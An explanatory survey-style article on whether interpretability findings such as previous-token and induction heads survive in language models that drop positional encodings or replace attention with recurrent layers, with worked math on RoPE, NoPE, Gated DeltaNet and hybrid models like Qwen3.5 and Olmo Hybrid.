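# Which interpretability findings survive when positional encodings and attention are replaced

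## What is being replaced, and what it means for a finding to survive

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's intermediate computations produce its output. In language models, it has produced findings about which internal parts copy text, track position, recall facts or cause refusals. Nearly all of these findings come from one design, the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether they are facts about transformers or about neural computation more generally. The problem now matters in practice because many recent open models keep the transformer's outline but replace the part that moves information between tokens.

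A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that add to this vector. The first mixes information across tokens, and the second, a small feed-forward network called an MLP, works on each position separately. The residual stream after any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, so researchers can study what a single component contributed. The replacements described below change the token-mixing part but keep the residual stream and the MLPs, which is some reason to expect that some findings will survive and others won't.

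### Softmax attention

In a standard transformer, softmax attention does the mixing. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query and a key, whose match determines how much one token reads from another, and a value, which is what it reads. For token $t$ reading token $s$, the weight and the output are

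$$a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},\qquad y_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,v_s ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. A last matrix brings $y_t$ to the width of the residual stream.

For example, with three tokens and $d=4$, the third token's query might have dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt 4$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head outputs (0.91, 0.33). The causal mask hides later tokens, so the second token attends only to the first two tokens, and the first attends only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1.

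Attention weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a head must always read from at least one token. The weights are also explicit numbers, one for each pair of tokens, which researchers can print as a grid. Much early work on transformers started from such grids, but they can only suggest what a model is doing. Singh (2026) warns in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model runs.

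### Position

Nothing in the formula depends on word order. If the first two tokens trade places and take their keys and values along, the third token's output does not change. Most transformers therefore add a positional encoding, and the usual one is now rotary positional encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_t$ for the rotation at position $t$,

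$$(R_t q)\cdot(R_s k)=q\cdot R_{s-t}\,k ,$$

so the match depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand. With a turn of 30 degrees per position and a query and key that both start as (1, 0), the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one and 0.5 at distance two. Different pairs turn at different speeds: the fast ones separate near neighbours, the slow ones register long distances.

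A NoPE transformer omits the rotation and has only the causal mask to tell early tokens from late ones. Some models fall between RoPE and NoPE. Qwen3.5 has a rotary factor of 0.25, according to Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, the documentation of a software library for running models, so a quarter of each head's dimensions rotate and the rest behave as they would under NoPE. RoPE can also be removed partway through training. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues removed it from a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) just before training the model on long texts. They hypothesized that the model's recurrent layers already carried enough information about order. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, the version without RoPE scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 76.9 for a version that kept a rescaled RoPE. At 4,000 tokens the two scored about the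 same.

### Recurrent layers

A softmax layer keeps the key and value of every past token, and the store grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it token by token. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, put attention, state-space models such as Mamba, and older recurrent networks into one notation, which (without a minor skip term) reads

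$$h_t=B_t x_t+A_t h_{t-1}\quad\text{with the output}\quad y_t=C_t h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $h_t$ is the state. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ sets how the new token enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer computes its output from the state. In Mamba all three depend on the current token, so a token can leave a lasting trace in the state or almost none.

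With a single number as the state, $A=0.5$, $B=C=1$, and inputs of 8, 4 and 2, the state is 8, then 8, then 6. The final state equals $0.25\times 8+0.5\times 4+1\times 2$. So a recurrent layer also has implied weights on earlier tokens, and Sieber and colleagues point out that these form a matrix of the same shape as an attention grid. But the weights here sum to 1.75, and other settings would make some of them negative. The layer can also run without computing them, so a researcher who wants the grid has to derive it.

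In the common notation, softmax attention fits the recurrent form only with an infinite state, because $\exp(q\cdot k)$ expands into an infinite series of powers of $q\cdot k$, and each power requires its own set of stored products. Linear attention drops the exponential and needs only a finite state, but it blurs tokens together. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a softmax layer with 32 heads holds 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens, while the recurrent layer in their model holds 1.05 MiB at any length. With such a small state, purely recurrent models do poorly at copying and exact recall, which is the main reason builders keep some softmax layers in hybrid models.

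Their recurrent layer is a Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix $S$ that works as a lookup table: multiplying it by a key returns the value stored under that key. The delta rule updates the table in one line,

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t q_t ,$$

with keys of length one and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the whole table. The bracket erases a fraction $\beta_t$ of whatever already sits under the new key, and the last term writes the new value there. Suppose the table holds 5 under some key and a token arrives with the same key and the value 8. With no fading and full erasure the entry becomes 8. Plain linear attention would add the two and hold 13.

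Olmo Hybrid replaces $\beta_t$ with $2\beta_t$, so an update can reverse the sign of the old entry, whereas the original rule could at most delete it. Merrill and colleagues adopted this change because it lets the layer express state tracking (following something through a long series of updates), which transformers cannot robustly do. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not make this change. Two models that both have "Gated DeltaNet layers" can therefore differ in what those layers can compute.

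### Convolutions, gates and shared keys

Three smaller changes usually come along with the recurrence, and for interpretability they matter more than their size suggests.

The short convolution is a fixed filter over neighbouring tokens. In Olmo Hybrid it spans four tokens and acts on the queries, keys and values before the delta rule applies:

$$\tilde{x}_t=w_0x_t+w_1x_{t-1}+w_2x_{t-2}+w_3x_{t-3}.$$

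The layer has built-in access to the previous token. In a standard transformer, some head has to learn to fetch it, and these previous-token heads are part of several well-known circuits, including the two-step induction circuit.

An output gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. If the gate were near zero, the head in the example above would write almost nothing, whatever its weights were. An ungated head can't suppress its output this way, which is one suspected cause of attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention for no obvious purpose.

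Grouped-query attention keeps the softmax but lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 sets for 32 heads, the 512 MiB above shrinks to 128 MiB. However, heads become less separate as units, because changing one set of keys changes four heads.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers intervene on a component to find out what it does. In a standard intervention called ablation, they set one head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and run the model again. Suppose a model is given "The box is red. The lid is blue. The box is" and assigns "red" a probability of 90 percent. If ablating a head lowers that to 20 percent, the head matters for this prompt, but the experiment does not show what the head contributes. It may carry the colour, or it may only keep some later layer within its normal range.

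Patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt in which the box is green, records the same head's output, and inserts it into the run on the first prompt. If the model now answers "green", the head's output carries the colour. If it still answers "red", the colour travels either by another route or by several at once.

Both methods work on any network, since every network has activations to overwrite, but what a patch isolates depends on the type of layer. In a softmax layer, the keys and values of "red" remain separate items, so a researcher can swap them without changing the rest. In a recurrent layer, the word has been merged into the state by the end of the prompt, and swapping the state also replaces what it holds about every other token so far. Barez and colleagues list how to trace causal effects across state updates among the questions that did not arise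 in work on transformers. They also describe a complication in mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the large hybrids and use a router to send each token to a few of many small MLPs. A patch in one layer of these models can change which experts run in the next, which mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of the rerouting.

### Which models have changed

The best-documented case is Qwen3.5. Qwen's model card for the 397-billion-parameter version lists 60 layers in 15 blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one gated attention layer. The 27-billion-parameter version repeats this pattern over 64 layers. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, an unofficial diagram of a successor, shows 30 recurrent and 10 softmax layers, so the three-to-one ratio has persisted across at least two model generations.

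Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter post by Nathan Lambert of the Olmo team, groups the other well-known hybrids by their recurrent part. Kimi Linear is in the Gated DeltaNet group with Qwen, while IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba layers. In the Olmo team's scaling experiments, standard transformers did worse than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet but better than hybrids with Mamba-2. A result about Mamba may therefore not hold for Gated DeltaNet.

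The newest release, from 30 November 2026, is Olmicro, a set of five small open models from Ai2. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a research suite in the tradition of Pythia, a 2023 model family used in many studies of training. According to *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, the models have four Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax attention layer, use no positional encoding, and come with 1,707 training checkpoints.

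| Model | Recurrent to softmax layers | Positional encoding in the softmax layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 to 15 | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | Qwen, Modular |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48 to 16 | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | Qwen, Modular |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30 to 10 | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 to 1 | none in the released model | Merrill and colleagues |
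| Olmicro, 275M to 2.7B | 4 to 1 | none | oaoage |

Outsiders can only guess at the designs of the leading closed models. Interconnects put the chance that at least one of the three frontier developers already uses a recurrent design at about 50%, and called this "a total guess".

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid as a matched pair

Most comparisons between a transformer and a hybrid are hard to interpret, because the two models also differ in their data, size and training. If a mechanism is present in Llama 3 but missing from Qwen3.5, any of these differences could be the cause, as could the architecture. Comparing Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 7B leaves fewer possible causes, because Ai2 built the hybrid to match Olmo 3 7B, its own earlier transformer. Ai2 also published the training code and logs.

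Olmo Hybrid closely but imperfectly matches Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 to keep size and training speed comparable, used the improved data mix from the larger Olmo 3 32B, smoothed the learning-rate schedule, and doubled the batch size in the middle phase of training. These changes seem unlikely to create or remove a mechanism, but removing RoPE might. The released Olmo Hybrid differs from Olmo 3 in both its recurrent layers and its positional encoding, so a difference between the two released models could come from either. Comparing the models before the long-context phase avoids this problem, because both still used RoPE then.

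In Olmo 3, only a quarter of the layers attend to the whole text. In the others, each token attends to a window of 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the windowed ones with recurrent layers. Comparing the two models therefore tests recurrence against *local* attention, and any mechanism located in Olmo 3's full-attention layers could still use the same kind of layer in the hybrid.

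Olmo Hybrid also learned faster, reaching Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. At an equal token count it is the more advanced model, so a mechanism that appears earlier in it may reflect faster progress in general. Interconnects reports that the Olmo 3 recipe for turning a base model into an assistant gave the hybrid better knowledge and worse extended reasoning. The pair is therefore a weaker control for behaviour that comes from that stage, such as refusal, than it is for the base models. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models, with one large pretraining run for each.

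### Four questions about a finding

"Does induction survive in hybrid models?" sounds like one question and is really four:

- Does the behaviour remain?
- Is the algorithm the same?
- Does the same kind of component carry it out?
- Can the same tool still read it?

Suppose a hybrid still completes A B ... A with B, and does so in the familiar two steps of linking B to the A before it and later looking up A, but uses a short convolution instead of a previous-token head for the first step. The behaviour and the algorithm are then the same, but one component is different. A script that scans attention grids for a previous-token head would find no such head, and someone reading its output might wrongly conclude that the model has no induction mechanism.

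The four answers need different evidence. A benchmark shows whether the behaviour remains, and ablation locates the components. A tool survives if it gives usable readings on the new model, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanisms. For example, TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting model internals, needs a separate adapter for Qwen3.5. The adapter, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*, makes attention optional for each layer and has to slice the gate out of the query weights before anyone can analyse them. Older scripts that expect attention in every layer will break on such a model. A tool's success can also mislead, because a simple classifier may read a property off the residual stream equally well in two models that compute it in unrelated ways.

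The claim that two models use the same algorithm is the hardest to establish. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on the mathematics of groups. One team explained the learned algorithm in terms of representation theory, a second found this incomplete and offered an account based on cosets, and a third showed that both accounts were partial and gave a framework that covered them. Because explaining even these small networks took three attempts, a claim that two language models use the same algorithm holds only at a stated level of detail.

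### Universality

The universality hypothesis gives a general reason to expect findings to carry over. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then working on image-recognition networks, proposed that different networks trained on similar tasks form analogous features and circuits, though their weights and wiring may differ. The idea is that the task and the data mostly determine what a network learns, so separate training runs reach the same solutions, much as unrelated animal lineages evolved eyes. The hypothesis was first proposed for convolutional networks rather than transformers, which counts a little in its favour here.

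Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings converge too. They find decent support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. They also report that steering vectors, knowledge editing and some other techniques have been carried over from transformers to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success".

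The opposing expectation, that mechanisms depend on architecture, has a solid argument behind it. Training finds solutions that a network can represent efficiently, and layers differ in what they can represent. A fixed-size state cannot hold a long text verbatim, so exact copying from far back must either use a softmax layer or become less accurate. Softmax layers, however, are bad at state tracking. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to evaluating code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can solve, so a mechanism for such a problem cannot have a counterpart in either parent. On this view, the solutions researchers found in transformers were partly workarounds for the transformer's own limitations.

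Both expectations allow that work done in the MLPs and the residual stream should change little when only the token mixing changes. They differ on tasks that move information between positions, and the deployed hybrids are a weak test of those tasks. About one layer in every four or five still uses softmax attention, so a mechanism that needs attention can still form there. A finding that survives in a hybrid is therefore weaker evidence for universality than the same finding in a purely recurrent model.

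## How models track position without positional encodings

Fetching the previous token is one of the simplest operations that move information between positions. In most transformers, previous-token heads use RoPE to do this. Some recent hybrids have no RoPE in their softmax attention layers, so these heads can form only if position information comes from somewhere else.

### Positional heads and content heads

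With its usual settings, RoPE rotates its fastest pair of numbers by one radian (57 degrees) per token and its slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues studied how Gemma 7B uses these speeds in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024). They measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys, which limits how much that pair can add to an attention score. In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer than the fast ones. The values, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause.

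A few heads were exceptions, including two of the 16 in the first layer, which relied on the fastest pairs. One of them attends to the current token and the other to the token just before it, whatever those tokens are. Barbero and colleagues call these positional heads and found that heavy use of the fast pairs consistently identifies them. Heads that attend by content use the slow pairs, which hardly rotate over ordinary distances and so preserve the match between a query and a key. At a distance of three tokens, the fastest pair turns a perfect match of 1 into −0.99, while the slowest leaves it at 1.00. Some heads use both position and content, such as one in Gemma that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe.

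The previous-token head has a simple recipe. Give every token the same query $\psi$, and give every token a key that is $\psi$ already turned forward by one step. RoPE then turns the query at position $t$ by $t$ steps and the key at position $s$ by $s$ more steps, so the two line up when $s=t-1$. For one pair turning by $g$ radians per token, the score at distance $\delta=t-s$ is

$$\|\psi\|^2\cos\big((\delta-1)\,g\big).$$

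With $g=1$ and $\|\psi\|^2=10$, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, the scores at distances 0 to 3 are 5.4, 10, 5.4 and −4.2. In a text of four tokens, the softmax gives the previous token 98 percent of the attention. One pair is not enough in a longer text, because the token at distance 7 is six radians past the peak, nearly a full turn, and scores 9.6. The other fast pairs turn at slightly different speeds, which breaks the near-tie. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single RoPE head can give the previous token arbitrarily close to 100 percent of the attention in texts up to any fixed length, and Gemma's positional heads closely resemble this construction.

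A pair's length is only an upper bound on its influence, but an intervention supports the same conclusion. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN to a small Qwen2.5 model in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. YaRN adapts RoPE to longer texts by making the slowly rotating pairs rotate even more slowly, while barely changing the fast ones. A positional head kept its attention pattern, while a content head shifted its attention to different tokens. This result covers only one head of each kind, but it is consistent with the division of labour between fast and slow pairs.

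Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with part of the rotation switched off. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error where lower is better. On the Wiki dataset, full RoPE reached 4.46 and NoPE 4.86. Switching off only the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity slightly, to 4.44. A model that rotated only the fastest quarter reached 4.53, which closes 83 percent of the gap between NoPE and full RoPE. On a second dataset, FlanV2, the same quarter closed 66 percent. So the fast pairs, which positional heads rely on, account for most of what RoPE adds. Qwen3.5 also rotates a quarter of its dimensions, though not necessarily at the same speeds.

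### Why one NoPE head cannot find the previous token

Without the rotation, a score depends only on the two vectors that go into it. Barbero and colleagues use a text of three tokens to show what this rules out: a start marker followed by the same word twice, say "ha ha". For the third token, both copies of "ha" have the same key and so get the same score $u$. If the start marker gets $b$, the weight on the previous token is

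$$a_{3,2}=\frac{e^{u}}{e^{b}+2e^{u}}<\frac12 .$$

A previous-token head must put nearly all its attention on the preceding token, but here no choice of weights can give that token more than half. The same calculation rules out a head that always attends to the current token.

The proof covers a single head that reads the tokens directly, as any first-layer head does. Such a head is more limited than the example suggests, because it has no information about the order of the earlier tokens. Gemma's previous-token head in layer 1 therefore cannot have a counterpart in the first layer of a NoPE transformer.

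Extra layers do not always help a model without positional encodings track position. Gelberg and colleagues consider a text that repeats one token, with no start marker. Every head averages identical values, so every position gets the same result, and the MLPs keep the results identical. The same happens in each later layer, so attention weights are uniform at every depth and the model cannot distinguish the fifth copy from the fiftieth. A RoPE model's outputs are also identical across positions on this text, since an average of identical values doesn't depend on the weights, but its attention weights do vary with distance.

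### Recovering position from the causal mask

One distinct token at the start is enough to change this. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a NoPE transformer can then recover every token's absolute position. Their construction needs one head. It gives every token the same key, so the token at position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over the $t$ tokens it can see. The value is 1 for the start marker and 0 for everything else. The output is then

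$$y_t=\frac{1+0+\dots+0}{t}=\frac1t .$$

At position $t$ the head outputs $1/t$, which is 0.5 at position 2, 0.25 at position 4 and 0.1 at position 10. A wide enough MLP can turn $1/t$ into $t$ or any other function of $t$. All the position information comes from the causal mask. If each token attended to the whole text, every position would average over the same tokens and get the same number.

In a real network, the signal fades with distance from the start. Positions 2 and 3 give 0.5 and 0.33, but positions 1,000 and 1,001 give 0.001000 and 0.000999. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for training, the last two would usually round to the same value. A model could spread the signal over several heads, but the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that they work well at 50,000 tokens.

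A second theorem extends this from absolute to relative position. Once $t$ is in the residual stream, a head in a later layer can include $(1,-t)$ in its query and $(s,1)$ in its key. Their product is $s-t$, so the score is highest at the current token and falls by 1 for every token of distance. For a previous-token head, the first MLP can write $\cos t$ and $\sin t$ instead. A later head can then use the query $(\cos(t-1),\sin(t-1))$ and the key $(\cos s,\sin s)$, whose product is $\cos(t-s-1)$. This is the same curve that the RoPE recipe gives with $g=1$.

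The impossibility proof and the recovery theorem don't conflict. In "ha ha", no first-layer head can attend more to one copy than the other, but the averaging head outputs 1/2 at the first copy and 1/3 at the second. The two copies therefore enter the second layer as different vectors and can have different keys there, whereas the impossibility proof assumes their keys are identical. Barbero and colleagues say they make no claim about several layers of heads. A NoPE model needs at least one more layer to do what a RoPE head can do alone.

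It is less clear what trained NoPE models do. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 107-million-parameter models on ten small tasks, such as copying and addition, and compared their attention patterns across encodings. NoPE's patterns were closest to those of Google's T5 scheme, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between tokens, and were among the furthest from RoPE's. They took this as a sign that NoPE models learn a relative scheme. However, their measure compares layers using only the most similar pair of heads, so one shared pattern is enough to make two layers look alike.

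The behavioural tests are more convincing. NoPE ranked best overall on inputs longer than those in training. A larger comparison used 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 1,024 tokens of code at a time. Within that length, RoPE did slightly better, with a perplexity of 2.15 against NoPE's 2.19 on one group of files. At 1,400 tokens, NoPE's perplexity was 2.12 and RoPE's was 252.

### Learning with RoPE and running without it

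Almost nobody trains large pure transformers with NoPE, because they learn worse that way, even though NoPE can represent position and copes better with longer texts. Gelberg and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens, and NoPE did worse than RoPE throughout training, ending at a perplexity of 23.77 against 21.72.

They looked for the cause at the start of training. For a given pattern, such as attention to the previous token, they defined a head's positional bias as how much more it favours that pattern than it would if it spread its attention evenly. The gradient of this bias limits how quickly training can strengthen the pattern. At initialisation, the gradients were much smaller in NoPE models than in RoPE models for both previous-token and current-token attention, and the difference grew with depth.

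Their explanation is roughly that when token vectors start close together, their attention scores are nearly equal, so each head averages almost uniformly. Uniform averaging can't push the vectors apart, so the same thing happens in the next layer. They prove that, with NoPE, if the vectors' initial spread is at most some small enough $\varepsilon$, then the positional bias and its gradients in every layer are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, however long the text. With RoPE, the rotation makes scores vary with distance even when all the tokens are the same.

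The theorem's premise that freshly initialised embeddings are close together is open to doubt. They are close in absolute terms because they are all small, but a normalization layer scales them to a fixed length before attention, which magnifies their differences. The measured gradients are better evidence because they don't depend on that premise. The theorem and the gradients both concern only the start of training, so they can explain a slow start more easily than a gap that persists for 16 billion tokens.

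The practical result is a procedure called DroPE (*dropping positional embeddings*), which trains a model with RoPE for most of pretraining, removes RoPE from every layer at once, and then trains a little longer so the model can adjust. The small run had 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without.

| RoPE removed after | Steps without RoPE | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (NoPE) | 16,000 | 23.77 |
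| 8,000 steps | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 steps | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| never | 0 | 21.72 |

The method also worked on models that had already been trained. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95 percent of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens of recalibration. The 1.7-billion-parameter version's average score on six benchmarks went from 60.3 to 60.6. Gelberg and colleagues applied the method to models as large as Llama 2 7B. The benefit is in handling long texts. When they hid a fact in a text twice as long as SmolLM's training texts, the recalibrated 360-million-parameter model found it 75 percent of the time. The original model found it 48 percent of the time with YaRN and never without it.

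This suggests that an explicit encoding matters far more during training than at inference. The trained model still needs positional information, but it can get this from the causal mask once it has learned how to use it. The encoding is not strictly necessary for learning, since the NoPE model did learn, though its perplexity ended up about 9 percent worse. Recalibration also changes the weights, so the missing encoding is not the only difference between the final model and the original. Olmo Hybrid also dropped RoPE late in training, although its recurrent layers provided a second source of information about order.

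By the argument above, a previous-token head in the first layer can't keep its pattern after the positional encodings are removed. Either a head in a later layer learns to attend to the previous token during those 2,000 steps, or the model does without such a head. A brief search found no study that measured the same heads before and after the removal. Scoring every head for previous-token attention before and after, and at a few checkpoints in between, would take little compute.

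The closest evidence is *Massive Activations in DroPE*, an informal experiment posted on LessWrong. It examines unusually large values inside queries and keys, which are distinct from massive activations in the residual stream. The DroPE model's queries had a much lower concentration of these values than the RoPE model's. Disrupting the values broke the RoPE model but only degraded the DroPE one. In Llama 2 7B with RoPE, the disruption damaged the use of information in the prompt (94.3 percent) far more than recall of stored facts (24.5 percent). Recalibration therefore seems to reorganise the queries, but the experiment doesn't show where any head attends.

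### How local layers supply position in hybrids

In a hybrid, the NoPE layers can use more than the causal mask to track position. The Olmo team guessed that the recurrent layers already carry enough information about order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. Most of the paper's models alternate full NoPE attention with sliding-window attention over the last $w$ tokens.

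Suppose a window layer averages the last 64 vectors. Its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, outputs two positions apart share 62, and outputs 64 or more positions apart share none. If the vectors are unrelated, the cosine similarity of two outputs (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is $1-d/w$ for distances $d$ up to the window size $w$. For a recurrent layer that multiplies its state by a decay factor $\lambda$ at each token, the similarity is $\lambda^d$. Full attention also averages, but over everything so far, so two outputs late in a long text share nearly all their terms whatever the distance between them.

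With these idealised formulas, the similarity at three distances comes out as follows:

| Layer | 10 tokens apart | 100 apart | 1,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 128 tokens | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Recurrent layer with $\lambda=0.98$ | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Full NoPE attention at position 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.94 |

Local layers thus add information about the distance between tokens to the residual stream, and this signal doesn't weaken as the text gets longer. A later NoPE head can use it to give recent tokens higher scores if its query and key matrices pick out similar directions, because a token's score then rises with its similarity to the current token. The two matrices are independent at initialisation, so this preference has to come from training.

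Dawes and colleagues checked each step in models of 120 and 350 million parameters. Nearby residual vectors were more alike than distant ones from the start, and this pattern strengthened with training and in deeper layers. The attention scores in the NoPE layers were almost flat at first but came to favour recent tokens early in training. The same happened in models with KDA, the recurrent layer of the Kimi models, which works like Gated DeltaNet but decays each channel of its state separately. The similarity pattern persisted on random tokens, so it does not come only from neighbouring words being related in real text. On random tokens, though, it carried over to the scores less reliably.

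Smaller windows gave a sharper trace and a lower loss, even though they use less compute. When the window layers had no RoPE either, models with large windows failed to train properly. That fits the proposed mechanism, but window size affects many other things, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the role of recency. A more direct test would remove the distance-dependent part of the similarity just before a NoPE head and check whether the head's preference for recent tokens disappears.

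A preference for recent tokens is also much less precise than a previous-token head. With a window of 128, the formula gives a similarity of 0.992 at distance 1 and 0.984 at distance 2. A head would have to magnify that difference several hundred times to single out the previous token. Exact short-range lookups in a hybrid are more likely to happen inside the local layers, because the window layers in most of these test models still had RoPE, and many recurrent layers have a short convolution.

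Dawes and colleagues cite a finding by Puvvada and colleagues that probes could read absolute position from the residual stream of all-NoPE transformers but not from that of hybrids. If hybrids encode position in how similar vectors are to each other, a probe that reads a single vector has little positional information to use, and its failure doesn't mean the model lacks that information. Patching has a related problem, because replacing one token's vector with one from a different prompt could also change its similarity to neighbouring vectors, and therefore how much later heads attend to that token.

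This account could apply to Olmo Hybrid, Olmicro and the recent Kimi K3, which also has NoPE attention. However, the tests only cover models with up to 350 million parameters and don't include the Gated DeltaNet layers of the two Olmo designs.

### Latent attention and a separate channel for position

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, keeps RoPE but applies it only to a separate part of each query and key. Each layer compresses a token into one short vector, from which all its heads unpack their values and the unrotated part of their keys. The rotated part of the key is computed directly from the residual stream. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. Each key has 48 numbers for content and 16 rotated ones for position, so a quarter of the key is rotated, as in Qwen3.5.

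The design keeps RoPE out of the compressed vector, but position could still leak in, because the residual stream it is computed from has already passed through earlier layers. S and colleagues trained probes to tell in which of 16 stretches of a passage a token stood, and to read several other properties. In layer 12 the results were:

| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
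| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 stretches | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The paper describes the probe's accuracy for position as near chance and concludes that the compressed vector discards position. But chance is 6.25 percent, and the probe's accuracy was three and a half times that. The compressed vector also retains 58 percent of the residual stream's accuracy for position, compared with only 49 percent for the next token. Some loss is expected for every property, since the compressed vector has 128 numbers instead of 512. The results fit a partial separation of content from position, but a stronger claim would need a comparison with a model that compresses its keys and values without giving position a separate channel.

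The same study classified all 192 heads by what they attend to, and all five induction heads it found were in layer 12. Earlier work on standard transformers had found induction heads spread over several layers. S and colleagues suggest that the shared compressed vector causes this concentration, because an induction head needs keys and values that fit each other. That might explain why heads within a layer cooperate, but it is a weaker explanation for why no other layer has induction heads, since every layer has its own compressed vector. The study used a single training run, had no standard transformer of the same size for comparison, and tested the model on simple children's stories after fine-tuning it on the same kind of text. The concentration in one layer could easily be an accident of that run. The strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, all before the induction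 heads, as the two-step induction circuit requires.

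## Induction without attention heads

The best-known use of a previous-token head is in induction, the completion of A B ... A with B. After "Avada Kedavra" appears in a story, induction lets a model predict "Kedavra" after the next "Avada", even if it never learned the phrase in training. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described attention heads that do this in many transformers and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Mamba's recurrent layers have no attention heads, so if Mamba performs induction, it must use some other component.

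### The circuit in a standard transformer

In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the letters are keys, each digit is the value of the letter before it, and the last C is a query, so the correct next token is 3. This task is called associative recall. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, compares seven architectures on the task. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, write out how a two-layer transformer solves such a task.

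In the first layer, a previous-token head acts at every position. At the 3 it reads C and adds a copy of it to the residual stream. The head's matrices, written together as $\Phi$, send this copy in a different direction from an ordinary C, so the two don't get confused. With $e(\cdot)$ for the starting vector of a token, the residual stream at the 3 becomes

$$x_4=e(3)+\Phi e(C).$$

The first term identifies the token itself and the second the token before it.

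In the second layer, an induction head forms a query from the last C. Its key matrix matches $e(C)$ with $\Phi e(C)$, so the score is some number $\tau$ wherever the preceding token was C and 0 everywhere else. The last C can see nine tokens, counting itself, and only the 3 fits. The 3 therefore receives a share of

$$\frac{e^{\tau}}{e^{\tau}+8}$$

of the attention, which is 25 percent for $\tau=1$ and 95 percent for $\tau=5$. The head then copies $e(3)$ to the last position, which raises the model's score for 3 as the next token. If $\Phi$ left the direction of C unchanged, the last C would also match itself and the earlier C.

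In an induction head, each repeated token attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Researchers usually find these heads by scoring every head on how closely it follows this pattern, so the method needs a grid of attention weights.

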